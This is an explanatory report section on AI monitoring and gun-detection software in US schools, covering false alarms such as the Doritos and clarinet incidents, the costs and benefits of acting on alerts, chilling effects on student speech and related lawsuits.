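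School records can also mislead a scoring system. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes a Florida district that shared students' grades and attendance records with the police, who used them to list potential future criminals. A student who often missed school because of a disability or illness could look more dangerous as a result. The school board ended the data sharing after 30 organisations campaigned against it.

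Hospitals have a similar problem when software is trained on staff decisions. Wong and colleagues trained an emergency-department model to predict orders for restraint or sedation, partly from patients' earlier orders. Suppose staff ordered restraint or sedation for 30 of 100 Black patients and 20 of 100 equally agitated white patients. The model would predict more orders for Black patients, and the orders already on their records would raise their predicted risk at the next visit.

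Those numbers are invented, and the model's high AUC can't show whether anything like this happened. The predictions could look perfectly calibrated for both groups because the test would use the same staff decisions as the training. To find out, a hospital would need a separate record of what patients did, such as video or notes from observers who didn't know what staff had ordered. Warning flags that staff add to patients' files by hand would need the same check, because a past flag can make staff quicker to see the next outburst as dangerous.

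### More software in some schools

If one group of students is monitored more than another, it can face more false alarms even when the software has no bias. Ray and Boitey cite a 2025 study that found surveillance technology was more common in large, urban high schools with higher shares of minority and low-income students.

Suppose a system wrongly flags 2% of harmless students a year, whatever their race. If 80% of Black students and 50% of white students attend schools that use it, it will wrongly flag 1.6% of all harmless Black students and 1% of all harmless white students. If it also misreads one dialect and so wrongly flags 4% of harmless Black students at those schools, their overall rate rises to 3.2%, more than three times the rate for white students. The differences in exposure and error rate multiply, so two fairly modest differences can produce a large gap in false alarms.

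Schools may have good reasons to use more security. In a survey of secondary students that Ray and Boitey cite, only 37% of Black students and 40% of Hispanic students agreed that they were safe from violence at school, compared with 53% of white students. If violence really is more common at a school, a larger share of its alerts will be correct, but that doesn't lower a harmless student's chance of being wrongly flagged.

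Ray and Boitey want companies to publish error rates and have outsiders test their products before schools adopt them. School districts' purchasing rules rarely require a structured review of how a product performs for different groups, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*. Even a careful review would miss the effect of unequal deployment if it compared only students at schools with the software. To measure that effect, a state would have to count false alarms among harmless students in all its schools, including those that use no monitoring software.

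## What does a false alarm cost, and when is it worth paying?

A wrongly flagged student may get a friendly question from a counsellor or spend a night in a cell. The outcome usually depends less on the software than on what the adults who receive the alert choose or are legally required to do.

### An arrest in Tennessee

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at a middle school in Fairview, Tennessee, was chatting with friends through her school email account, which Gaggle monitored. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, though she isn't. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's."

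Police arrested her that morning. Her mother told Lurye that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. According to the family's lawsuit, her parents couldn't talk to her until the next day. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required her to have a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. Her mother praised the teachers there, but two years later the girl was still terrified of running into one of the officers.

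This account comes mostly from one side, because the school district didn't respond to Lurye. The mother calls the message "wrong" and "stupid" but says the rest of the chat showed that it wasn't a threat. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished staff had treated the message as a "teachable moment". He has an interest in blaming the school, but he is right that the same alert could have led to nothing worse than an embarrassing conversation.

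An alert can also come from outside the school. A Florida lawyer told Lurye about a client who joked about school shootings on a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and officers arrested the girl at school within hours.

### Seventy-two examinations in Polk County

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to require these examinations for people who seem to pose a risk to themselves or others.

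Nobody has published how many of the 72 were warranted. To estimate that, an outsider would need at least the number of students the examiners judged to be in danger and the number of alerts that were about suicide rather than violence. Some cases would still be unclear, because a student whom doctors sent home after a day may have been in danger when the alert went out.

The lasting effects are just as uncertain. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that a very large number of children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging, but he gave no figure. WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* says there is little public data on how many students suffer lasting harm. If half of the examinations were needless, 36 children went through one they didn't need, while another 36 may have got urgent help.

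### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Gun detectors recognise objects rather than behaviour, so their alerts should be the easiest to check, because a person can look at the picture and decide whether it shows a gun. In Baltimore County, Maryland, armed police responded to an alert even though people had checked it.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting for a ride home from football practice at Kenwood High School, eating Doritos that their coach had handed out. The school's cameras ran Omnilert's gun-detection software. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

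| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | School safety staff and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, describes the police response alleged in the students' legal complaint. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

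Maryland's inspector general for education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item, and not to the bag, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Omnilert said the lighting on the bag had made it look like a gun. On either account, the software classified what Allen seemed to be holding and had no information about whether he meant anyone harm.

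The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators said that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation, which arrived as another text. Any of the fifteen people who received the alert could have made the same mistake. The district said it had trained administrators in person but had no attendance logs to prove it. WMAR 2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also cites the report's finding that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

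Of the district's thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The reviewers were therefore stopping nearly all false alarms, and they stopped this one within two minutes. But if one cancelled alert in 1,000 still reaches the police, a district with several thousand alerts will send armed officers to several harmless students.

The claim also became more definite as people passed it on. The software reported a possible gun, and 19 minutes later officers were looking for a person with a weapon. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the software had 90% confidence in its alert. Such a score usually reflects how closely an image resembles the guns in the training data. Few of the alerts needed the police, so anyone who read the score as a 90% chance of a gun would have been badly misled.

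The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks only for moving objects and doesn't consider race. But software can ignore race and still misread objects more often next to dark skin, and only a comparison of false-alarm rates across skin tones would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have reported the boys if they had been white, which no test of the software can answer. By then, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where officers had handcuffed him.

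The district accepted the recommendations, which included training staff and police twice a year and reviewing how many people receive alerts. On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. They claim that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that the schools lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent, according to *Four Black teenagers deserved safety… They were met with guns*, a page from the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group that represents them. They also allege in the complaint that Omnilert's reviewers saw the image and missed the error before the district's staff caught it. No court has ruled on these claims.

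The students want damages and an order that would stop the county from using such software until it has proper procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations. Their lawyers also recommend that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers be told when a call began with an AI alert. Both changes seem easy to make, and the first might have prevented this encounter.

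The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267* describes a similar case at Parkville High School, in the same county as Kenwood. An Omnilert alert led police to search the building while students waited in a supervised area. The police found no weapon.

### A clarinet and a ring binder

On 9 December 2025, software from ZeroEyes flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. According to News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), the boy was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day and held his clarinet like a shouldered rifle. ZeroEyes says trained employees check every alert before sending it. The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms until dispatchers looked at the image again and told him the suspected rifle might be an instrument. The officer found the boy in the band room, where students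 were hiding.

The superintendent said the system had worked as intended. ZeroEyes' co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told The Washington Post (*A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, 2025) that the company didn't think it had made an error and that sending the police was better than not sending them. He also said school and police officials want an alert even if there's only "a fraction of a doubt". A parent defended the system too, saying that other families didn't know about the costume.

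It was an understandable mistake but still a false alarm, and it mainly harmed the students and staff who hid from a gunman who didn't exist. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that reviewers will lean towards calling an object a weapon when a computer has flagged it as a gun and they know seconds may be critical. That makes human review less reliable than a test with reviewers under no pressure would suggest.

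TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off Wi-AI during a pilot, after it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The system is meant to detect concealed weapons from the way Wi-Fi signals bounce off people and their belongings. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and the superintendent said the system was nowhere near that.

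Even 95% accuracy might have been too low. If it meant that 5% of harmless students set off the detector, a school with 2,000 students would have about 100 false alarms every morning. The maker, CurvePoint, says Hempfield was a test site and blames "environmental challenges". The district will get its money back.

Gun detectors do also find guns. SecurityInfoWatch reports that one district's system identified six real firearms, though that doesn't mean it prevented six shootings.

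### What schools pay

Baltimore County's contract with Omnilert costs $2.6 million over three years, or about $90 a year for each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted. Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* that the city of Baltimore's schools agreed to pay Evolv $5.5 million. Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, is spending about $20 million on Evolv's scanners, according to Undark. A traditional metal detector costs at most about $10,000, plus the staff to run it.

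Schools pay licence fees for these systems, and false alarms also take up staff time. If a guard took 30 seconds to dismiss each of the 504 daily false alarms at the imaginary school with 200 cameras, the work would take more than four hours a day. Schools could use that time and money for something else, and Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Undark that they may end up not doing other things that would be more effective. This is plausible, but it needs evidence about the alternatives, and counsellors and conflict-resolution classes don't work equally well everywhere either.

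Frequent false alarms also make real alerts less useful because staff begin to ignore alerts, a problem called **alarm fatigue**. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned The Washington Post about it after the clarinet lockdown. Kennesaw State University, for example, opened only 34% of its Social Sentinel alerts over six months. If software caught 80% of threats but staff opened a random 34% of its alerts, they would see only about 27% of the threats.

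Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive system worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, lowering the threshold raised the number of violent people flagged from 10 to 16 of 20, but also raised false alarms from 98 to 294. Suppose staff act on 90% of alerts at the higher threshold and only half at the lower one. They would then respond to nine violent people at the higher threshold and eight at the lower one, which produces almost three times as many alerts.

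### A rule for when to act

Suppose the chance that an alert is right is p. If staff act on it, they do some good, B, when it is right and some harm, C, when it is wrong. B is the benefit of a rightful intervention compared with doing nothing, and C is the harm of a wrongful one, including the staff time it takes. On average, acting does more good than harm if

pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

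p > C / (C + B)

If a wrongful intervention does as much harm as a rightful one does good, staff should act only when an alert is more likely right than wrong. If a rightful intervention does 99 times as much good as a wrongful one does harm, they should act whenever the chance that the alert is right is above 1%. A low PPV (the share of alerts that are right) can therefore be acceptable, depending on how bad the violence would be and how much the intervention achieves.

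Suppose that a guard at the imaginary school takes two minutes to walk over and look when a fight alert comes in, and that stopping a fight early is worth two hours of the guard's time. Going is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is correct is above a threshold of 2/122, or about 1.6%. Without human review, only 0.6% of the alerts were correct, so walking over each time would waste more time than it gained. With a good reviewer, 22% were correct, so the guard should go.

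The earlier test for school attacks had a likelihood ratio of 99. Among 50 million students, 50 of them future attackers, about one alert in 10,000 was right. If preventing an attack does 10,000 times as much good as a wrongful intervention does harm, acting on alerts is worthwhile when more than one in 10,001 is right, so this test roughly breaks even. If each wrongful intervention does one unit of harm, stopping 49 or 50 attacks would do about 495,000 units of good, and the false alarms would do about 500,000 units of harm.

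Whether 10,000 is a reasonable ratio depends on the intervention. If an attack does $40 million worth of harm, the ratio implies that one wrongful intervention does $4,000 worth. That might be about right for a frightening visit from the police, but it seems far too low for a strip search and a night in jail, and far too high for half an hour with a counsellor.

The next table keeps the harm of a police visit at 1 and shows how the threshold changes with the response. The harm figures for jail (10) and a counsellor (0.01, or $40) are assumptions.

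| Response to each alert | Harm if wrong (C) | Attacks it prevents | Benefit if right (B) | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night in jail | 10 | All | 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Police visit | 1 | All | 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| Police visit | 1 | Half | 5,000 | 1 in 5,001 |
| Talk with a counsellor | 0.01 | Half | 5,000 | 1 in 500,001 |
| Talk with a counsellor | 0.01 | 1 in 20 | 500 | 1 in 50,001 |

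If police visits prevent only half of the attacks, the alerts would need to be right twice as often as they are to justify the visits. To justify jailing every flagged student, the alerts would need to be right ten times as often as they are, even if jailing prevented every attack. They are more than accurate enough to justify a talk with a counsellor, even if it stops just one attacker in 20.

Armed responses also carry a risk of death, which an average can hide. Suppose one in 10,000 armed stops of harmless students killed the student, and that an attack kills three people. That risk alone would put the threshold at about one in 30,000, before counting any fear or humiliation. The remark about not running away suggests that at least one officer at Kenwood had a similar risk in mind.

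The rule adds up harms and benefits across different people, which not everyone accepts. A harmless student who is handcuffed doesn't benefit from an attack prevented at another school. The law generally requires police to have grounds to suspect the particular person they search, and a one-in-10,000 chance is far too low to meet that standard. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer, told Undark that weapons detectors are "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines", meaning that officials will treat an alert as enough reason for a search. Someone who agrees with him could use the rule to decide when to talk to a flagged person but require much stronger evidence before anyone uses force.

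### When a low PPV is acceptable

School staff who defend monitoring often argue that a wrong alert does little harm if a kind adult follows it up. The table supports this, but it assumes a test far better than any real one. With two future attackers among 50 million students, which is closer to the real US rate, the same test would be right about once in 250,000 alerts. A talk would still be worth having if it prevented half of the attacks, but not if it prevented one in 20. With COMPAS's likelihood ratio of 4.3 instead of 99, about one alert in 5.8 million would be right, and every response in the table would do more harm than good.

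The defence also depends on the response staying gentle. Suppose that 99 in 100 wrongly flagged students talk to a counsellor, but one in 100 spends a night in jail because somebody calls the police. The average harm rises about elevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.11, and nearly all of it falls on the student who was jailed. Schools therefore can't judge their monitoring by the typical false alarm. Most false alarms in Baltimore County ended with a cancelled text message, and the 13-year-old in Tennessee was presumably unusual among students whom Gaggle flagged.

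Counsellors' time is limited too. Talking to each of the 500,000 flagged students for half an hour would take 250,000 hours. That is a year's work for roughly 180 counsellors if each spends 1,400 hours a year with students. If those hours would otherwise go to students who had asked for help, the true cost of a talk is much more than $40.

Some wrongly flagged students benefit from the attention. If that benefit outweighs the downsides of the talk, C is below zero and, under the rule, the school should act on every alert. But this justifies talking to unhappy students, not predicting attacks. A school that relies on this argument should check whether the software finds such students better than teachers, tip lines or a short questionnaire would.

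### Zero tolerance and threat assessment

Being able to choose a gentle response makes a low PPV tolerable, but some schools don't have that choice. In 2023, Tennessee passed a zero-tolerance law that requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. It isn't clear whether the law compelled the report about the 13-year-old, whose message didn't mention the school.

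Whether such a law does good depends heavily on what the police do with the reports. In the earlier invented example, one in 4,000 students who made a threat was a future attacker. That rate is above the threshold for a police visit, even if visits prevent only half of the attacks, so reporting every threat would be better than doing nothing if that were the response. The rate is well below the threshold for a night in jail.

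Schools can also use threat assessment, in which staff hold interviews first and involve the police only if the threat seems serious. Suppose the interviews correctly identify 90% of future attackers and wrongly flag 9% of other students, a likelihood ratio of 10. Of the 100,000 students in the example who made threats, the police would then visit about 9,000 harmless ones instead of 99,975, but they would miss two or three of the 25 attackers.

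On the values used above, and if police visits prevent every attack, interviewing first avoids 91,000 units of harm by sparing 91,000 students a visit. The attackers missed by the interviews do about 25,000 units of harm and the interviews themselves do another 1,000, so interviewing first is clearly better. It would be worse if a police visit did less than about 0.3 units of harm, which might be true of a quiet phone call between an officer and a parent. It would also be worse if the interviews were much less accurate than assumed here. They may well be, since staff in the National Academies' case studies couldn't easily tell high-risk students from others.

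The interviews do seem to make schools' responses gentler. In 2012, Dewey Cornell and two colleagues published a randomised trial of his version of threat assessment, covering 201 students who had made threats at 40 schools in Virginia. Students at schools that used it had about four times the odds of getting counselling, and about a third of the odds of a long suspension, compared with students at the other schools.

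This is good evidence about C, although it comes from the programme's own developer. It provides very little evidence about B. At the US rate of school attacks, 40 schools would have one attack about every 2,400 years on average, so no trial of that size could show whether the gentler approach prevents at least as many attacks as calling the police.

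## Does being watched make people hold back?

A student who has heard about the 13-year-old arrested in Tennessee may keep certain subjects out of her school account. This is a **chilling effect**, in which people avoid lawful speech, reading or asking for help because they think someone is watching.

Students can't know exactly what triggers an alert, because Gaggle keeps its list of blocked words private and a trained model has no simple list to publish. A student who knew the triggers could avoid them and write freely about everything else. Without that knowledge, she can only be sure of not triggering an alert if she avoids whole topics, such as guns, suicide or how angry she is.

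False alarms make students hold back more because being harmless doesn't protect them from an alert. Suppose a harmless student values writing about something at V, expects an alert to do her harm L, and thinks the chance of an alert is r. She will write only if V > rL. If only dangerous students set off alerts, r would be zero for her. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged about 10% of students in a year, or about three in a class of 30, so most students there probably know someone it has flagged. If she hears about arrests but not about the alerts that staff closed, her estimates of r and L may be much too high, but she will still act on them.

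More accurate software wouldn't entirely stop students from holding back, because a student who has suicidal thoughts and doesn't want her parents to know is afraid of a correct alert.

Holding back can also change how accurate the alerts are. Suppose students type 1,000 jokes about violence and ten real plans a year, and the software flags them all, so about 1% of alerts are correct. If half of the jokers and eight of the ten planners hold back, 500 jokes and two plans remain, and only about 0.4% of alerts are correct. The share would rise if jokers held back at a higher rate than planners, but planners have more reason to be careful.

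### What students say

Most of the survey evidence comes from two groups that campaign on school surveillance. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) has urged the US Department of Education to declare that harmful monitoring practices violate civil rights law. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has drafted a model state law on school surveillance and encourages people to oppose the technology. Both have published results that favour monitoring, which makes their surveys more credible.

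The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand* reports the latest survey, of 1,030 high school students, 1,018 parents and 806 teachers, conducted between June and August 2025. In it, 87% of students and 89% of teachers said their school monitored students' online activity, but only 50% of parents did. The monitoring chapter gives no figure for how many students hold back.

The most recent figures on whether monitoring makes students hold back are in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022). Students said how far they agreed that they didn't share their "true thoughts or ideas" online because they knew about the monitoring, and whether it made them more careful about what they searched for. The center's *Student Activity Monitoring Software Polling Research Slides* (2021) report answers to the same questions from a year earlier.

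| Students surveyed | Number | Don't share true thoughts | More careful with searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, school monitors | 348 | 48% | 78% |
| 2021, school monitors | 319 | 58% | 80% |
| 2021, school doesn't monitor or student doesn't know | 101 | 36% | 66% |

In the last row, more than a third of students who didn't know of any monitoring at their school still agreed that monitoring made them hold back, so the other rows don't measure the effect of school monitoring alone. Some students may have been thinking of parents or technology companies, and some people agree with almost any statement in a survey. The 22-point gap between the two groups in 2021 is a better guide to the effect of school monitoring than the 58%. With samples this small, the true gap could be from about 11 to 33 points. Schools that monitor may also differ from other schools in ways that affect the answers.

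Being more careful with searches isn't always harmful, either. A student might avoid looking up depression, but she might also avoid pornography or websites that sell essays. In 2022, 66% of teachers agreed that monitored students were less likely to visit websites that might help them, such as those about mental health support, but that figure measures teachers' beliefs rather than students' behaviour.

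Some groups of students were more likely to say they held back. In 2022, 60% of students with learning differences said so, compared with 45% of other students, and 56% of boys did, compared with 42% of girls. The figure was 67% for students with physical disabilities, but that group had only 48 students, so the true figure could easily be 13 points higher or lower.

LGBTQ+ students are less comfortable with monitoring than other students. In a survey of 1,316 students by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), 35% of LGBTQ+ students and 55% of others said they were comfortable with it. The overall figure was 49%, down from 63% in 2022 but close to the 50% recorded in 2021, so 2022 may have been an unusual year.

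The ACLU report *Digital Dystopia* (Marlow, Greytak and colleagues, 2023) used a national YouGov survey of 502 students aged 14 to 18. Of these, 32% said surveillance made them feel they were always being watched, and 24% worried that it limited what they felt able to look at online. These answers describe feelings rather than behaviour, and they concern all kinds of school surveillance, including cameras. Students in the ACLU's focus groups did report changing their behaviour, saying they avoided telling teachers about abuse, foster care or mental health problems. If this is common, surveillance could make it harder to find the students schools bought it to identify, but the focus groups included only a few dozen students, too few to show how common it is.

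### What people do

Records of behaviour are better evidence than surveys because they don't depend on people explaining their own motives. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the US government was monitoring internet use. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney examined whether people then read fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects. He chose 48 articles using the Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism-related keywords. They included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016). He compared their traffic before and after the leaks over 32 months.

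Traffic fell sharply. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research institute where Penney was a fellow, puts the drop at nearly 30%, while Common Dreams (2016) gives 20%. One figure is probably the immediate drop and the other the difference between the averages before and after. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that the average fell by 526,614 views a month. If that was a 20% drop, the articles had been getting about 2.6 million views a month.

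Fear isn't the only possible explanation for the drop in traffic. An article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that news about the leaks may have distracted people from terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in the subject shortly before the leaks, making later traffic look low by comparison. But Citizen Lab adds that traffic fell further for topics that people in a separate survey had rated as especially sensitive, a pattern that fear would produce but distraction might not.

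Experiments can separate these explanations by reminding only some participants, chosen at random, that someone may be watching. Elizabeth Stoycheff did this in *Under Surveillance* (2016), then asked people how willing they would be to comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder's effect on their willingness depended on whether they thought others disagreed with them and whether they considered surveillance justified. She measured what people said they would do, not whether they posted.

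It is hard to say how far these results apply to schools. The effect could be stronger there, because a student may know someone the police have visited, whereas adults reading Wikipedia ran almost no risk of a visit. But a student can also search on her own phone, and her school account would then show a large drop in searches even if she had read everything she wanted to. Penney's page counts also can't show whether his missing readers found the same information elsewhere.

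A chatbot user who is frightened by his own violent thoughts faces a similar choice, because the company may pass what he types to the police. OpenAI could look for a chilling effect by comparing how often users mentioned such thoughts before and after August 2025, when it described its police referrals. A fall would be more worrying if those users had been asking for help than if they had been asking how to build a bomb.

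### The lawsuit in Lawrence

On 1 August 2025, nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school board, the district and an assistant principal in Kansas over the Gaggle software, according to FindLaw. They object that it could remove files as well as flag them. The Budget (2025), the student newspaper at Lawrence High School, reports that the complaint cites cases in which art and journalism students had their work flagged and seized. The complaint also alleges that student journalism was subject to review and restraint before publication.

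The students argue that this violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, and the Fourth, which bans unreasonable searches. Among other concerns, the journalists had argued in 2024 that the scanning would discourage critical reporting on district staff (Knight First Amendment Institute, *School Surveillance Systems Threaten Student Privacy, New Knight Institute Lawsuit Alleges*). Administrators agreed to exempt the journalists' files, but the students claim the district never honoured the exemption (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

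The district denies violating anyone's rights. It asked the court to dismiss many of the claims and noted that its Gaggle contract had ended in summer 2025, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. But Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district didn't tell the court it was using similar software from ManagedMethods. The students then extended their complaint to cover the new software.

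The journalists also asked for records about the switch, and the district wanted almost $13,000 to process the requests. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026) reports that Judge Kathryn Vratil found the district had not acted in good faith when it failed to respond in time. In July 2026, she ordered the district to pay the students' legal fees and costs.

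That ruling concerns public records, not whether the scanning was lawful. A jury trial is scheduled for January 2027. *Beyond the Classroom* reports that courts have disagreed about how the Fourth Amendment applies to digital monitoring of students. One court upheld the scanning of emails on a school's servers because the school had notified students, while another recognised a student's right to privacy in personal social media messages. Files in a school account look closer to the first case.

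Even if the students win, the case may reveal little about how many others hold back. Removing a student's file is direct censorship, which differs from a student deciding not to write it. The students who sued have also been unusually willing to speak up. In August 2025 they asked for an emergency order, claiming that school officials were suppressing their reporting on the lawsuit, according to Student Press Law Center's *Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district* (2025). The judge denied the request, noting that the district had already withdrawn a ban on publication. A student frightened into silence by the software would be much less likely to sue, so neither the nine plaintiffs nor the thousands who didn't sue can show the size of the effect.

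### Feeling safer and hoping to be noticed

Many students like being monitored, or at least don't mind. In the ACLU's survey, 40% of students said surveillance made them feel safe and 34% said protected, while 14% said anxious and 7% said unsafe. Marlow and colleagues call this a false sense of security because they found no independent evidence that the technology works. They may be right, but feeling safe at school is valuable in itself and may help students concentrate.

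Support also depends on what the monitoring is for. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), 78% of students and 79% of parents were comfortable with schools monitoring activity to find urgent threats to others. But in CDT's *Off Task* (2023), 68% of students and 69% of parents were concerned about schools analysing data to predict which students would commit crimes, violence or self-harm. Students and parents seem to accept searches for threats much more readily than predictions about children who haven't made any.

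A few students may write more because someone is reading, like the student in the Highline district who used the software to ask for help. For a student who can't face approaching a counsellor, an alert may be the easiest way to start a conversation. None of the surveys described here asked students whether they had written something in the hope that an adult would see it. A future survey could ask that, as well as whether they had avoided writing something because of the monitoring.

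### Would classmates report fewer threats?

Monitoring would do the most harm if it made students less likely to report threats by others. Marlow and colleagues cite a Secret Service investigation which found that the vast majority of averted school attacks came to light because other students raised concerns directly with the school or local authorities. Monitoring could discourage such reports by making students trust adults less. A student might also avoid typing "he says he'll bring a gun" for fear that the software would flag her as the threat.

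Even a small fall in reports from classmates could matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that these reports expose 20 plots a year and scanning would expose two more. If scanning led classmates to make 10% fewer of those reports, the total number of plots exposed would stay the same. Scanning could also increase reporting, because monitoring might convince students that the school takes threats seriously.

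None of the studies described here tests whether monitoring reduces reports by classmates. Such a study would be far more practical than one that counts attacks. The state whose tip line Thulin and colleagues studied received about 4,500 tips a year. Chance would usually move that total by only a few percent, so a 10% fall would stand out. But tip lines get busier as students learn about them, so researchers would need to compare districts that start scanning with similar districts that don't.
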